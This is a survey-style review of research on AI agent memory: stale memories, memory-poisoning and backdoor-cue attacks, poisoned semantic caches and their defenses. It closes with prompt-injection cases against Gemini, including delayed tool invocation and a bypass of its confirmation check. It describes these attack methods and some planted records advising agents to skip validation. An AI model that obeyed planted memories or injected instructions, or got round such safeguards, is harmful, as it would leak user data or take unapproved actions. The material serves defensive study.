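Strong agents often do consult both memory and the current state of the world. *Recall or Recheck?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten people's phones over more than a year. Each agent had a memory that stopped at an earlier date, while the phone's messages, calendar and files kept changing. Some of the 513 tasks required records that had since disappeared from the phone, while others required only information still on it. The agents weren't told which kind of task they had.

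When a task required old records, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.7-Flash searched both memory and the phone 98% to 99% of the time. When the phone alone was enough, they skipped memory in 21% to 41% of tasks. The much smaller UI-Venus-2-9B searched only the phone in 22% to 27% of the tasks that required old records, and failed every time it did so.

Outdated memories didn't seem to hurt the strongest agent, Qwen3.8-Max, overall. On tasks where a recent update had replaced older information, it succeeded 60.4% of the time without memory and 63.2% to 71.7% of the time across eight memory systems.

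Differences in setting, as well as in models, probably help explain the contrast with the calendar experiment. On the phone, the agent has to query memory as a separate source, and it must work in the current apps to finish the task. In the calendar experiment, the old call is already in the conversation, where the agent can copy it, and nothing in the task prompts the agent to check the documentation. People also revise plans and files often, whereas a tool's field names seldom change, so an agent may have more reason to recheck plans and files. Neither study tested these explanations directly, although the higher search rate among agents with notes is consistent with them.

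Even recent frontier models can miss an outdated memory when they can check only some of their memories. Nakayashiki (*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, 2026) gave agents six one-line memories and let them inspect the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory said that a discount had driven customers away and the company must not use it again. In half the episodes, a newer record had withdrawn that conclusion. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, inspected this memory's source in 20.1% of episodes in one run and 23.1% in another. Choosing two at random would have included it 33% of the time. When the conclusion was out of date, the models still followed it in about three quarters of their decisions.

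The models inspected the memory's source much more often, in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes, when the memory left out the bad result and the prohibition. They may have neglected the source of the prohibition because it took the discount out of their plan, rather than because they trusted a firm statement more. Nakayashiki's earlier work found that agents mostly check memories that support the plan they already favor. The agents also used both of their checks every time, so the wording changed which memories they checked but not how many. In a later experiment, the models inspected the source in 17.0% of episodes when they could check two memories and 88.7% when they could check four.

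### Declining to look, or having nothing to find

A low rate of lookups doesn't prove that an agent decided not to look. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied whether tool logs can reveal attacks, using a false rule that makes an email agent send messages to an outside address. In some experiments, the rule was already in the agent's context, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to read a stored memory before writing the email in only 2 of 30 successful attacks, compared with 53 of 60 harmless tasks. Leong first concluded that agents decline to retrieve what they already have in context, but later withdrew that conclusion.

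But in those attacks the memory store never contained the rule, so the agent couldn't have retrieved it. Leong therefore ran a new test that kept the rule in context and varied only the contents of the store. Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved the rule in 108 of 108 trials when the store held it and in 0 of 108 when it didn't. The agent listed its memory's contents in every trial. In four of the trials without the stored rule, it also requested entries that didn't exist, using names it had apparently made up from the rule in its context.

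GPT-4.1's results were also 108 and 0. But it sometimes issued several tool calls at once, so in 140 of its 324 sessions the log doesn't show whether it had the retrieved rule before it drafted the email.

At least for these two models and prompts, having a copy of an item in context is not enough to stop an agent from retrieving the same item from memory. Every prompt told the agent to consult its memory first, so the perfect retrieval rate partly reflects that instruction. The test also implies that researchers running other experiments have to show there was something to find before they attribute a missing lookup to trust in memory.

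*Experience Rot* meets that standard where the documentation was complete. Agents in every arm had equal access to the current documentation, and when it was the only place that listed the fields, all the agents without experience searched it and found the answer. Only 1% of agents with out-of-date experience searched, and that can't be because there was nothing to find.

Leong's test also does not measure whether agents check outside sources. The context and the memory store held the same false rule, so retrieving the stored copy could only seem to confirm the one in the context. An agent can read its memory in every trial without consulting an independent source.

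## Planting false memories that replace a lookup

Besides relying on outdated memories, an agent may skip the documentation because of a false memory that an attacker planted. The false content first has to reach the agent in a document, a web page, a tool's output or an ordinary message. The memory system then has to store it and recall it in a later session, and the agent has to act on it instead of checking. Some attempts fail at each stage, so an attack can write to memory almost every time and still rarely change what the agent does.

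### From storage to action

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied sleeper memory poisoning, their term for planting false memories that have no effect until a later conversation touches on their subject. The attacker controls only something the user asks the assistant to process, such as a document, a web page or a code repository. In the first test, six models processed 700 pairings of a document with a false claim about the user, and the researchers recorded whether the claim ended up in memory. In the second, they placed 400 of the claims directly in memory among harmless entries and began a new conversation without the document, so that they could see how a model uses false memories even if it seldom stores them.

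Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 planted instructions for two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they searched the agent's memory for the instruction. If they found it, they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the response reflected the instruction.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows 310 planted memories through 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The agent receives each piece of false content in a file or message during one task, and can act on it in a later, harmless task. A judge model rated most stages using evidence such as stored records and service logs rather than the agent's own account, and it agreed with two human raters on about 91% of a sample.

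In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied how long a planted memory keeps influencing an agent. They added one instruction to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with a series of ordinary tasks. They used 155 such series and five memory systems. In the hardest version, the series mixed four kinds of work, and the memory already held about 48 earlier conversations.

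| Experiment | Stored | Recalled | Acted on | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues: memories meant to change actions, related requests | 6.5% to 97% | 94% to 98% | 60% to 89% of those recalled | 3% to 66% |
| Dash and colleagues: OpenClaw | 34% | not separated | 17% of those stored | about 5% |
| Dash and colleagues: HERMES | 67% | not separated | 65% of those stored | about 43% |
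| Chen and colleagues: average of 24 combinations | 84.2% | 76.1% of all cases | 53.7% of all cases | 50.3% |
| Yang and colleagues: memory already filled | 48% to 100% of series | 5% to 44% of later tasks | 0% to 5% of later tasks | 0% to 45% of series, at least once |

(For OpenClaw and HERMES, the last column multiplies the two rates for each type of attack and averages the results.)

The rates are not directly comparable because the attacks and later tasks differ, but they show where attacks fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly by not storing false memories. When it controlled its own memory tool, it stored only 6.5% of the false memories meant to change its actions, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. But when such a memory was already in its context and was relevant to the user's request, Claude acted on it 60% of the time.

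Whether the assistant recalls a false memory depends mostly on the subject of the user's request. In the same tests, a separate model chose which memories to show the assistant. It included the false one for at least 94% of related requests but at most 18% of unrelated ones, and the attack succeeded end to end on at most 5% of unrelated requests. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will later ask about.

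The agent's design also matters, since OpenClaw and HERMES ran the same model. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it chooses to call a search tool. Loading memory into every session thus makes a planted memory more dangerous.

Even so, OpenClaw is not safe in general. When it used its own memory system and GPT-5.5, 57% of the attacks in MemSecBench succeeded, about ten times the rate in the benchmark by Dash and colleagues. The two benchmarks tested it with different models, and MemSecBench designs each later task to overlap with the planted memory, which probably explains part of the gap. Across all 24 combinations in MemSecBench, attacks failed most often after recall. On average, the agent saw the false memory but did not adopt it in about 22% of all cases.

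A low success rate per task can understate the risk from a false memory. In the MemoryDojo results, an agent using the memory system Memora carried out the attacker's goal in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of the task series. False memories can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a planted instruction may save a record of doing so. Later sessions can recall that record alongside the original or instead of it. Yang and colleagues found such records in all five memory systems, and they suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established practice.

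### Competing with true memories

The best-known early attack of this kind is MINJA, short for "memory injection attack". The attacker is an ordinary user who shares an agent's memory with other people and plants false records in it just by asking the agent questions. According to Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, the original 2025 paper reported that more than 95% of injections succeeded and that more than 70% of attacks produced the intended result on most datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues suspected that these figures depended on the memory being nearly empty.

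The researchers tested this on an agent that answers questions from hospital records. The attack planted a claim that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. The researchers then asked the agent how long the first patient's last intensive care stay was, and counted the attack as successful if the agent used the wrong patient's data. They tried 50 versions of the attack on each of two models.

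| Model | Success, empty memory | Success, six true records | Success, six true records and more recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% | 27.27% |

Only two of the six true records concerned the patient, but they were enough to crowd out or outweigh most of the false ones. The Llama model still accepted almost 100% of the injections, but the attack success rate was zero. More of the false records reached the model in the last column, where the agent recalled up to ten records instead of three and the attacker made four attempts to plant the claim instead of two. The extra attempts alone had made little difference.

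The re-test was narrow, using one pair of patients, one question and two older models. The retriever also compared text character by character, which favored true records that mentioned only the first patient's number. A retriever that compares meaning might have ranked the records differently.

A larger experiment supports this. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested MINJA on agents whose memories already held 2,000 harmless entries. The three memory systems tested extract what seems important from conversations and rewrite it, rather than saving the conversations unchanged. MINJA relies on a chain of reasoning that this process tends to shorten or break up, and it succeeded in only 1% to 26% of tests.

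The researchers' own attack did much better, succeeding in 77% to 95% of tests with a single planted entry. It ties the false claim to an unusual cue so that the memory system keeps the two together. The entry stays inactive until a later request contains the cue, which makes it a backdoor in the agent's memory rather than in the model's weights. When the researchers planted the false claim without a cue, the memory systems stored it at least 87% of the time, but it was never the top result in the test searches.

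Adding true memories offers little protection against this kind of attack. As the number of harmless entries grew from 1,000 to 7,000, the planted entry remained the top result for more than 95% of requests containing the cue, presumably because no true entry resembled it. However, the cue has to appear again when the agent is used. It might be in a web page or email the agent reads, or be a phrase the user is likely to type.

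A full memory is therefore a partial defense. It makes the agent less likely to recall a false entry that competes with other entries only on subject matter, as in the hospital test and MemoryDojo, but it doesn't have this effect when the false entry has a cue that the attacker can make appear again.

### What the planted memory claims

Whether a planted memory replaces a lookup depends on its content. One kind of planted memory is a false fact that seems to answer the question. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email with a false new address for a colleague. The assistant saves the address and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. Without that memory, the assistant might have checked the contact list or earlier correspondence.

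The tests covered 16 scenarios delivered by email or calendar invitation, using five memory systems and four models. Each assistant began with memories of a simulated working week. The assistants stored about 98% of the planted content. Only the two memory systems that transformed incoming content before saving it sometimes failed to store the attack. The average activation rate was about 60%.

Rewriting a memory can also make it more dangerous by removing the detail that would have prompted the agent to check it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a planted payment procedure that is valid only until the end of June. If the memory system keeps the payment details but drops the date, the agent may follow the procedure in July without any sign that it has expired.

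A false fact can change what an agent looks up without preventing the lookup. In the hospital experiment, the agent still had to query the database for an answer, but it searched for the wrong patient.

A false preference is more direct because the agent then has a memory that the user wants a step left out. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a web page makes an agent remember that its user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity at login. The instruction to save the preference can take effect at once or wait until the user next agrees to something. An attack on Google's Gemini also used this delay. HERMES stored 76% of the delayed instructions and later acted on 93% of those it stored. OpenClaw stored 68% but acted on only 14% of those.

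MemSecBench includes a case close to a skipped check. An attacker plants a rule that a smart-home assistant should share information, including the state of the locks and cameras, with an after-sales group without asking for confirmation again. When the homeowner later requests a maintenance summary, the agent finds the rule in memory and sends everything. The agent followed the rule in all four combinations of agent, memory system and model that the researchers describe. They chose the four as illustrations, so this does not show how often such a rule works.

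Agents tend to repeat what worked before, a habit that *Experience Rot* documented with genuine records and that false records of success exploit. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested this with a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies documentation that the agent reads, and code in the document writes records of supposedly successful tasks into memory. Some of these records contain advice to skip validation or to mark a check as passed when none took place. The memory held 100 harmless records and 10 planted ones. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent recalled 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were planted.

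The planted records made up 9% of the memory but almost half of what the agent recalled. This was probably partly because they covered the same tasks as the requests, such as cleaning data and checking its structure. The attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documentation and that the attacker knows which files the agent will read.

Srivastava and He write that the planted records led the agent to skip validation and reuse stale results. However, their experiment measured only which records the agent recalled, not what it did next. It therefore doesn't show that the agent skipped checks, which is the kind of harm the paper is about.

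A false record can also cause a lookup. Dash and colleagues describe an attack they call "false precedent insertion", in which a file contains an invented log of a completed task, including a step that fetches a configuration file from an address the attacker controls. The agent saves the log as something that worked and fetches the file from the same address the next time it does a similar task. The memory gives the agent a reason to visit the attacker's address and less reason to find out where the file should come from.

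OpenClaw stored 32% of the false precedents, and 12% of those influenced a later session, compared with 73% and 35% for HERMES. These figures cover several attacker goals, so they don't show how many precedents led to a fetch. HERMES can also turn a completed task into a reusable skill, which it may revise during use. A planted step that causes no error looks like a step that works, and later revisions may depend on it.

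The last kind of claim is that a source deserves trust. Companies already try to plant such claims for commercial gain. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* how companies hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens an AI assistant with a prompt that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend the company in future. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

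These figures count only attempts, so they don't show how many assistants saved the entries or whether any later answer changed. Pulipaka and colleagues did find that commercial claims were among the easiest to get into memory in their tests. In the simple model of the decision, such a memory raises the agent's estimate of how useful the source would be. The agent might then visit the company's site when it would otherwise have answered directly, or stop searching after reading that site, but Microsoft's figures don't measure either effect.

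### Wrong answers and skipped checks

The experiments measure several different outcomes, and none of the main results compares the number of lookups with and without the planted memory.

- In the hospital re-test and MemPoison, the outcome is an answer that uses the wrong data or follows the planted claim.

- Pulipaka, Torres, Yang and Dash and their colleagues count responses or actions that reflect the attacker's goal. Some of these goals involve skipping a step. Dash and colleagues include bypassing verification or authentication among their six goals, for example, but they report results by type of attack and not by goal.

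- MemSecBench requires proof of a consequence outside the agent, such as a message that a server received. In the smart-home case, that consequence includes a missing confirmation, but the overall success rate mixes it with cases in which the harm has nothing to do with a check.

- MemoryGraft counts recalled records only.

Safety tests that inspect an agent's work instead of its answer could help fill this gap. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 tests that pair a harmless user request with something harmful in the agent's working files. Seven involve poisoned memory or history. Each test has its own script, which searches the files and logs left by the run for evidence, such as a poisoned memory record, of a particular unsafe behavior. The same method could show that an agent skipped a required check even when its final answer looked normal.

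The best evidence so far that a memory can stop a lookup comes from experiments without an attacker, mainly *Experience Rot*. Records that the researchers wrote also misled the agents in that study, so a planted record of success would probably suppress lookups too. How often is unknown, because the researchers' records were already in the agent's current conversation, while a planted memory would first have to be stored and recalled.

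### Filtering what enters memory

Since the agent tends to treat what it recalls as true, several of these studies try to keep false memories from being stored. This is difficult because a false fact may not look like an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors for prompt injection. The best one, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit instructions or repeated the same claim, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past tasks or workflows. It raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate from 68% to 62%.

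Another approach is to tell the model not to save anything that outside content asks it to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the wording of such a rule. Against the original attack, the improved rule cut the storage of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs to 6.2% or less in all six models. When they let the attack adapt to the rule, the rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. A defense that works well against a fixed attack may therefore fail against an attacker who knows about it.

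Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score, based partly on a model's assessment of the answer and partly on other checks. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out malicious entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. The scores in effect measured the model's confidence, which a well-phrased falsehood could raise to the maximum. No later filter that relied on the same scores would have caught the malicious entries.

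Torres and colleagues check each memory entry before the agent saves it and again when the agent recalls it. Their stricter settings take into account where the entry came from and whether it contains an instruction, so an instruction from an unknown sender gets more scrutiny than one from the user. They report that this made their own attack much less successful, with little loss of usefulness. Srivastava and He propose that agents cryptographically sign their own records, but did not test the idea.

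Repairing poisoned memories is also difficult. When Chen and colleagues had agents try it, the agents removed or neutralized the false content in 86.3% of cases, preserved all the true memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Losing a true memory is usually the milder error, because the agent can look the fact up again if another source still has it, whereas an agent that keeps a false memory may see no reason to look.

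## Poisoned answer caches

A semantic cache, which sits in front of the model and matches questions to stored answers by meaning, can also replace a lookup. Returning a stored answer bypasses the model, so the agent doesn't decide whether to look something up and the model can't check the answer for errors.

Caches save time and money. *Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2025) cites research in which more than 30% of queries to language models resembled other queries in meaning. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer semantic caches on their cloud platforms, and the largest open-source version is GPTCache. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* that a cache can also store an agent's actions, such as calling a weather service after a question about the weather in Tokyo.

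### The similarity rule

Like a retriever, the cache turns each question into a vector, called its embedding. It compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The cache reuses a stored answer when

cos(E(new question), E(stored question)) ≥ τ

Here E(·) is the embedding of a question, and τ is a threshold chosen by the operator.

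Suppose the shop's cache holds the question "How many days do I have to return a laptop?" and the correct answer, 30 days. For opened laptops and for phones, the limit is 14 days. Five new questions arrive, with these invented similarities:

| New question | Similarity | Is "30 days" right? | Reused at 0.80 | Reused at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the return period for laptops? | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
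| How many days do I have to return an opened laptop? | 0.93 | No | Yes | No |
| How long can I wait before sending back a new notebook computer? | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many days do I have to return a phone? | 0.84 | No | Yes | No |
| Do you repair laptops? | 0.60 | No | No | No |

With a threshold of 0.80, the cache saves four agent runs but gives two wrong answers, while a threshold of 0.94 saves only one run but gives no wrong answers. If a run costs r and a wrong answer costs w, the lower threshold is worth 4r − 2w and the higher one is worth r, so the lower threshold is better only if a wrong answer costs less than 1.5 times as much as a run. No threshold gets all five questions right, because the question about opened laptops is more similar to the stored question than the question about notebook computers is.

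Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) measured this trade-off in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* with 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries. "Served" is the share of all requests the cache answered, and "wrong" is the share of all requests it answered incorrectly.

| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: served | Chatbot prompts: wrong | Search queries: served | Search queries: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
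| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

Even at 0.99, about one in eight reused answers to search queries was wrong. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower, because a human check found the benchmarks' labels unreliable for very similar questions.

The rule also doesn't test whether the stored answer was right. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), a cache stored an agent's answers without verifying them, and 62% to 92% of the answers it reused were wrong. The agent's fresh answers were wrong about as often, so the cache was repeating the agent's mistakes.

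### Planting an answer for other users

When several people share a cache, an attacker can deliberately make it reuse an answer for the wrong question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied such attacks in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (January 2026). Their attacker is an ordinary user who can send questions, read the answers and time the responses, but can't edit the cache and doesn't know its embedding model or threshold. The attacker sends a request that produces a harmful answer but has an embedding close to that of an ordinary question. The cache stores the request with its answer, then returns that answer to the next person who asks the ordinary question.

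The researchers call this a key collision and trace it to the cache's purpose. In a hash function built for security, a tiny change in the input changes the output completely, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same output. A semantic cache needs the opposite property because it has to match different wordings of the same question, and tolerating more variation leaves more room for false matches.

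Two versions of the attack were tested on 50 ordinary questions. In GPTCache, 83.1% of the questions matched a planted entry under the first version and 86.9% under the second, and 77.1% and 81.1% received a response that followed the attacker's instructions. The match rates were 78.2% and 80.6% on Amazon's service and 86.7% and 88.3% on Microsoft's. Without an attack, none of the questions matched. Match rates varied little with the language model behind the cache, ranging from 81.0% to 84.6% across five models.

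Hiding the embedding model gives only partial protection. When the attacker used the same model as the cache, at least 92% of questions matched. The four models tested formed two pairs. When the attacker used the other model in the cache's pair, about 79% to 87% of questions matched, compared with about 50% to 60% for a model from the other pair.

Another experiment tests something closer to the decision to look something up. Its cache stored tool calls with their results, so a match skipped both the model's reasoning and the actual call. Planted entries matched in 90.6% of tests, and the share of tasks with the correct tool call fell from 93.2% to 8.7%. (The paper's formula defines the 8.7% as the rate of the attacker's tool call, but its discussion describes it as the remaining accuracy.) The 90.6% figure measures skipped calls, which the main experiments on planted memories don't, but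 not all of those calls were necessarily lookups, because some tools in the benchmark don't retrieve information.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on a financial agent that could place trades. An attacker planted an entry whose stored response included an order to sell a stock. When another user asked about market news, the cache returned that response and the agent sold the user's shares. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and made no trade. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

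Wu, Wang and colleagues ran a larger test, with 500 attempts per condition and 1,000 other questions in the cache. They counted an attack as successful if the returned answer had the meaning the attacker wanted. With default settings, 76% to 93% of attacks succeeded on the Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba services, depending on the service and how the researchers wrote the attack. In a separate test on GPTCache, 95.7% of questions worded differently from what the attacker expected received the planted answer, even when the attacker didn't know the embedding model.

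As with agent memory, competing entries lowered the attack's success rate only if they closely resembled the targeted question. Increasing the number of other cached questions from none to 5,000 barely changed the rate. A stricter threshold had little effect until it passed 0.95.

Planted answers may not last long. Alibaba's default setting deletes an entry after 10 seconds, and GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries by default, so new questions on a busy service soon push old entries out. The attacker then has to keep planting the answer. The success rates apply only while the entry is in the cache, so the share of users affected over a day could be much lower.

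### No chance to doubt the answer

A model can ignore a poisoned memory or check it against another source. It has no chance to do either with a poisoned cache, because the user receives the cached answer once the question matches, however implausible that answer is.

When the cache answers in place of the agent, the model never runs, so neither an instruction to verify important facts nor a setting that forces a search has any effect. The agent's tool log is empty, just as it is when the model answers from its own knowledge. But the cache can record every match, so an operator could count how often it replaced a run of the agent, then rerun some of those questions to see which would have led to a lookup.

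A cache that stores an intermediate result rather than the final answer is a partial exception, because the agent continues from that result and might notice a problem in a later step. But it would have to doubt something that looks like the output of its own tool.

### Checking whether the stored answer fits

The agent can't check a cached answer, so the cache has to. In *Similarity Is Not Validity* (September 2026), Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose a way to do this. They call a match valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including its facts, constraints and instructions. Similarity between questions doesn't guarantee this. If two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the stored answer is the Matterhorn, the match is invalid because the answer is wrong, even though the questions are identical.

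The attacker is again an ordinary user who can't edit the cache, but this one knows the matching rule and has full access to the embedding model. The defense is based on the assumption that the language model answers any plain rewording of the targeted question correctly. Under that assumption, the attacker must add something to the question to get a false answer, and the defense checks for that addition.

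The first check deletes parts of the stored question and measures whether what remains is closer to the new question:

gain = max over shortened versions s of cos(E(s), E(new)) − cos(E(stored), E(new))

Suppose the full stored question has a similarity of 0.91 to the new one, and its best shortened version has 0.96. The gain of 0.05 suggests that the deleted part didn't belong. Shortening an honest rewording usually lowers the similarity, so the gain is near zero or negative.

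Deleting a polite phrase such as "please tell me" can also produce a gain, so a second check tests whether the deleted text influenced the answer. This check triggers if the deletion makes the question clearly less similar to the stored answer, or if a deleted word appears in the answer but not in the new question. The cache rejects the match only if both checks trigger, and the model then answers as usual. The cache does most of the computation when it stores an entry, so neither check needs to call a language model while a user waits.

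Other defenses ask a model for help. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, have a model write the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a fresh answer and compare them with the start of the stored one. Another option is a judge model that decides whether the two questions can share an answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared these defenses on the key-collision attack, the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues, and a new attack of their own that uses short, fluent questions. They set each defense to reject about 5% of harmless matches. The table shows how often a poisoned answer still got through:

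| Defense | New attack | Attack from the cloud tests | Key-collision attack | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% | none |
| Stricter threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% | none |
| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 108.5 ms |
| Judge model | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion and answer checks | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.02 to 0.12 ms |

LaCache did much better in the main tests of its own evaluation, letting through 0% to 14% of successfully planted answers, depending on the attack, and keeping 85% to 93% of harmless matches. The attacks explain part of the difference, because Liang and colleagues mostly tested answers that differed sharply from the correct one. They acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation, and an attack whose answer began normally and turned harmful later succeeded in 17.0% of attempts. They also tested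 questions that the model answered without tools. If a question requires a search, the first 20 tokens may be only a guess, and so a weaker standard for judging the stored answer.

The deletion and answer checks reduce the number of cache hits. In a replay of one set of requests through GPTCache, the share of questions answered from the cache fell from 100% to 92.6%, and no poisoned answers got through. On three collections of real prompts, the checks rejected 3.5%, 7.4% and 30.6% of matches. The highest figure overstates the loss of useful answers, because 84.2% of the matches in that collection were invalid even without an attacker, and most of the rejected matches were invalid.

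Xin and Abouelseoud took their chatbot prompts from the same collection, but only about 11% of their matches were wrong, even at a looser threshold. The two studies used different embedding models, which probably explains much of the gap. A threshold that works with one model may therefore be unsafe with another. Operators also need to know whether a higher or lower score is stricter. In Microsoft's Azure cache, a lower score is stricter, and the company warns in its documentation, *llm-semantic-cache-lookup policy*, that settings above 0.2 may cause mismatches.

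An attacker who knew the victim's exact wording and designed the entry to evade the checks still succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without the defense. The cache must also compare everything the attacker wrote, because the checks can miss text in earlier messages if it uses only the last message of a conversation. The checks look for added text, so they can't catch ordinary model errors or outdated answers.

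### Separate caches for separate users

The most direct protection is to give each user a separate cache, so that an attacker can poison only their own answers. Azure lets operators divide the cache by user or by group, although members of a group can still poison each other's answers.

Giving each user a separate cache removes much of the benefit of caching. One person rarely asks the same thing twice, as Wu, Wang and colleagues note, so most of the savings come from reusing answers between people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues expect separate caches to produce fewer matches, more model runs, longer waits and duplicate entries, but neither team measured these effects. Separate caches also wouldn't stop a user's agent from reading a malicious page, giving a wrong answer and storing it for the next time that user asks.

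A defense that uses fewer resources keeps the shared cache but adds a secret string to every question before computing its embedding, so an attacker can't easily predict which questions will match. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the best version lowered the match rate of planted entries in GPTCache by 21 percentage points, but most of the attacks still worked.

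## Injected instructions and trained-in triggers that set off a lookup

A poisoned cache or memory can prevent a lookup. An attacker may also want to cause one, so that the agent opens a private file, contacts the attacker's server, or reads a page the attacker wrote. The attacker can do this by putting instructions in text the agent reads, or by training the agent's model to call a tool whenever a chosen cue appears.

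### How text becomes a tool call

Suppose a shop employee asks the agent to summarize a supplier's email, and the email contains an instruction to search the staff's files for a price list. Since the employee's request and the email are both in the model's context, the model may treat the email's instruction as a request too. If it does, it writes an ordinary tool call, and the surrounding software runs the search with the employee's permissions.

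Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The supplier can't open the shop's files, but the agent can, and the file server receives a valid request from an approved program working for an approved user. Checking the agent's permissions therefore doesn't stop the attack. To stop it, the software would have to determine whose instructions the call carries out.

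In the simple model of the decision, a false memory raises p_before for the user's question. An injected instruction can instead add a new task that depends on a file's contents, without changing that question. The agent can't know those contents without opening the file, so p_before for the new task is close to zero and the lookup seems clearly worthwhile.

### Google's attempts to protect Gemini

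Public reports on Google's assistant Gemini describe several rounds of safeguards and ways around them. The earliest is *Google Gemini*, a 2024 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger found that hostile content, such as an image the user asked about, could make the assistant call its flight, hotel and YouTube tools without the user asking for them. He calls this automatic tool invocation.

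The same content could not make Gemini call the Workspace tool, which reads the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google had built in a rule that kept Gemini from calling sensitive tools in any turn where untrusted data entered the context. A turn is one user message and the assistant's response to it.

But the untrusted text stays in the context after the turn ends, so Rehberger wrote an email whose instructions applied to the user's next request. Gemini retrieved the email in one turn. When the user sent another message, Gemini searched the user's files for a document and displayed its contents, although the user had asked for neither. This technique is called delayed tool invocation, and the search is a clear case of an induced lookup. Rehberger demonstrated it on video but gave no success rate.

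The delay worked because the rule depended on when outside text arrived, not on whether that text had prompted the call. The newest input in the second turn was the user's own message, so the rule no longer applied, and the model acted as though the user had asked for the search. The harm was limited at the time because Google had already closed a known route for sending such data to an attacker.

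In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* showed that the same delay bypassed the protection on Gemini's memory tool, so a hostile document could plant false memories that outlasted the conversation. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. The user had to keep talking to Gemini after it read the document, and Gemini displayed a notice whenever it saved a memory. Rehberger recommended that the assistant ask the user to confirm every sensitive call, including in later turns, once untrusted data has entered a conversation. However, an assistant that reads email all day would probably ask so often that people stopped reading the question.

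In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) explored how much damage such attacks could do by demonstrating 14 scenarios on their own accounts. They used calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to attack Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. The victim only had to ask an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up. Some scenarios involved lookups, such as Gemini opening a web address, which revealed the user's location. In others, it deleted calendar events, opened smart-home windows or started a video stream.

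Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical. Their rating combines the possible damage with a likelihood score, the average of six judgments that include how much equipment and expertise the attacker needs. The rating therefore reflects how practical an attack is rather than how often it succeeds.

Google received the report in February 2025. In June it replied that it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded all 14 scenarios on working products. Nassi and colleagues estimated that mitigations could lower the risks to between very low and medium.

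Yair's employer, the security company SafeBreach, then looked for ways around the new defenses. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Gemini now refused the old kind of delayed instruction in every attempt. By trial and error, the company's researcher inferred that the new check probably compared the user's latest reply with the assistant's previous message, and allowed the call if Gemini had asked whether to do something and the user had said yes.

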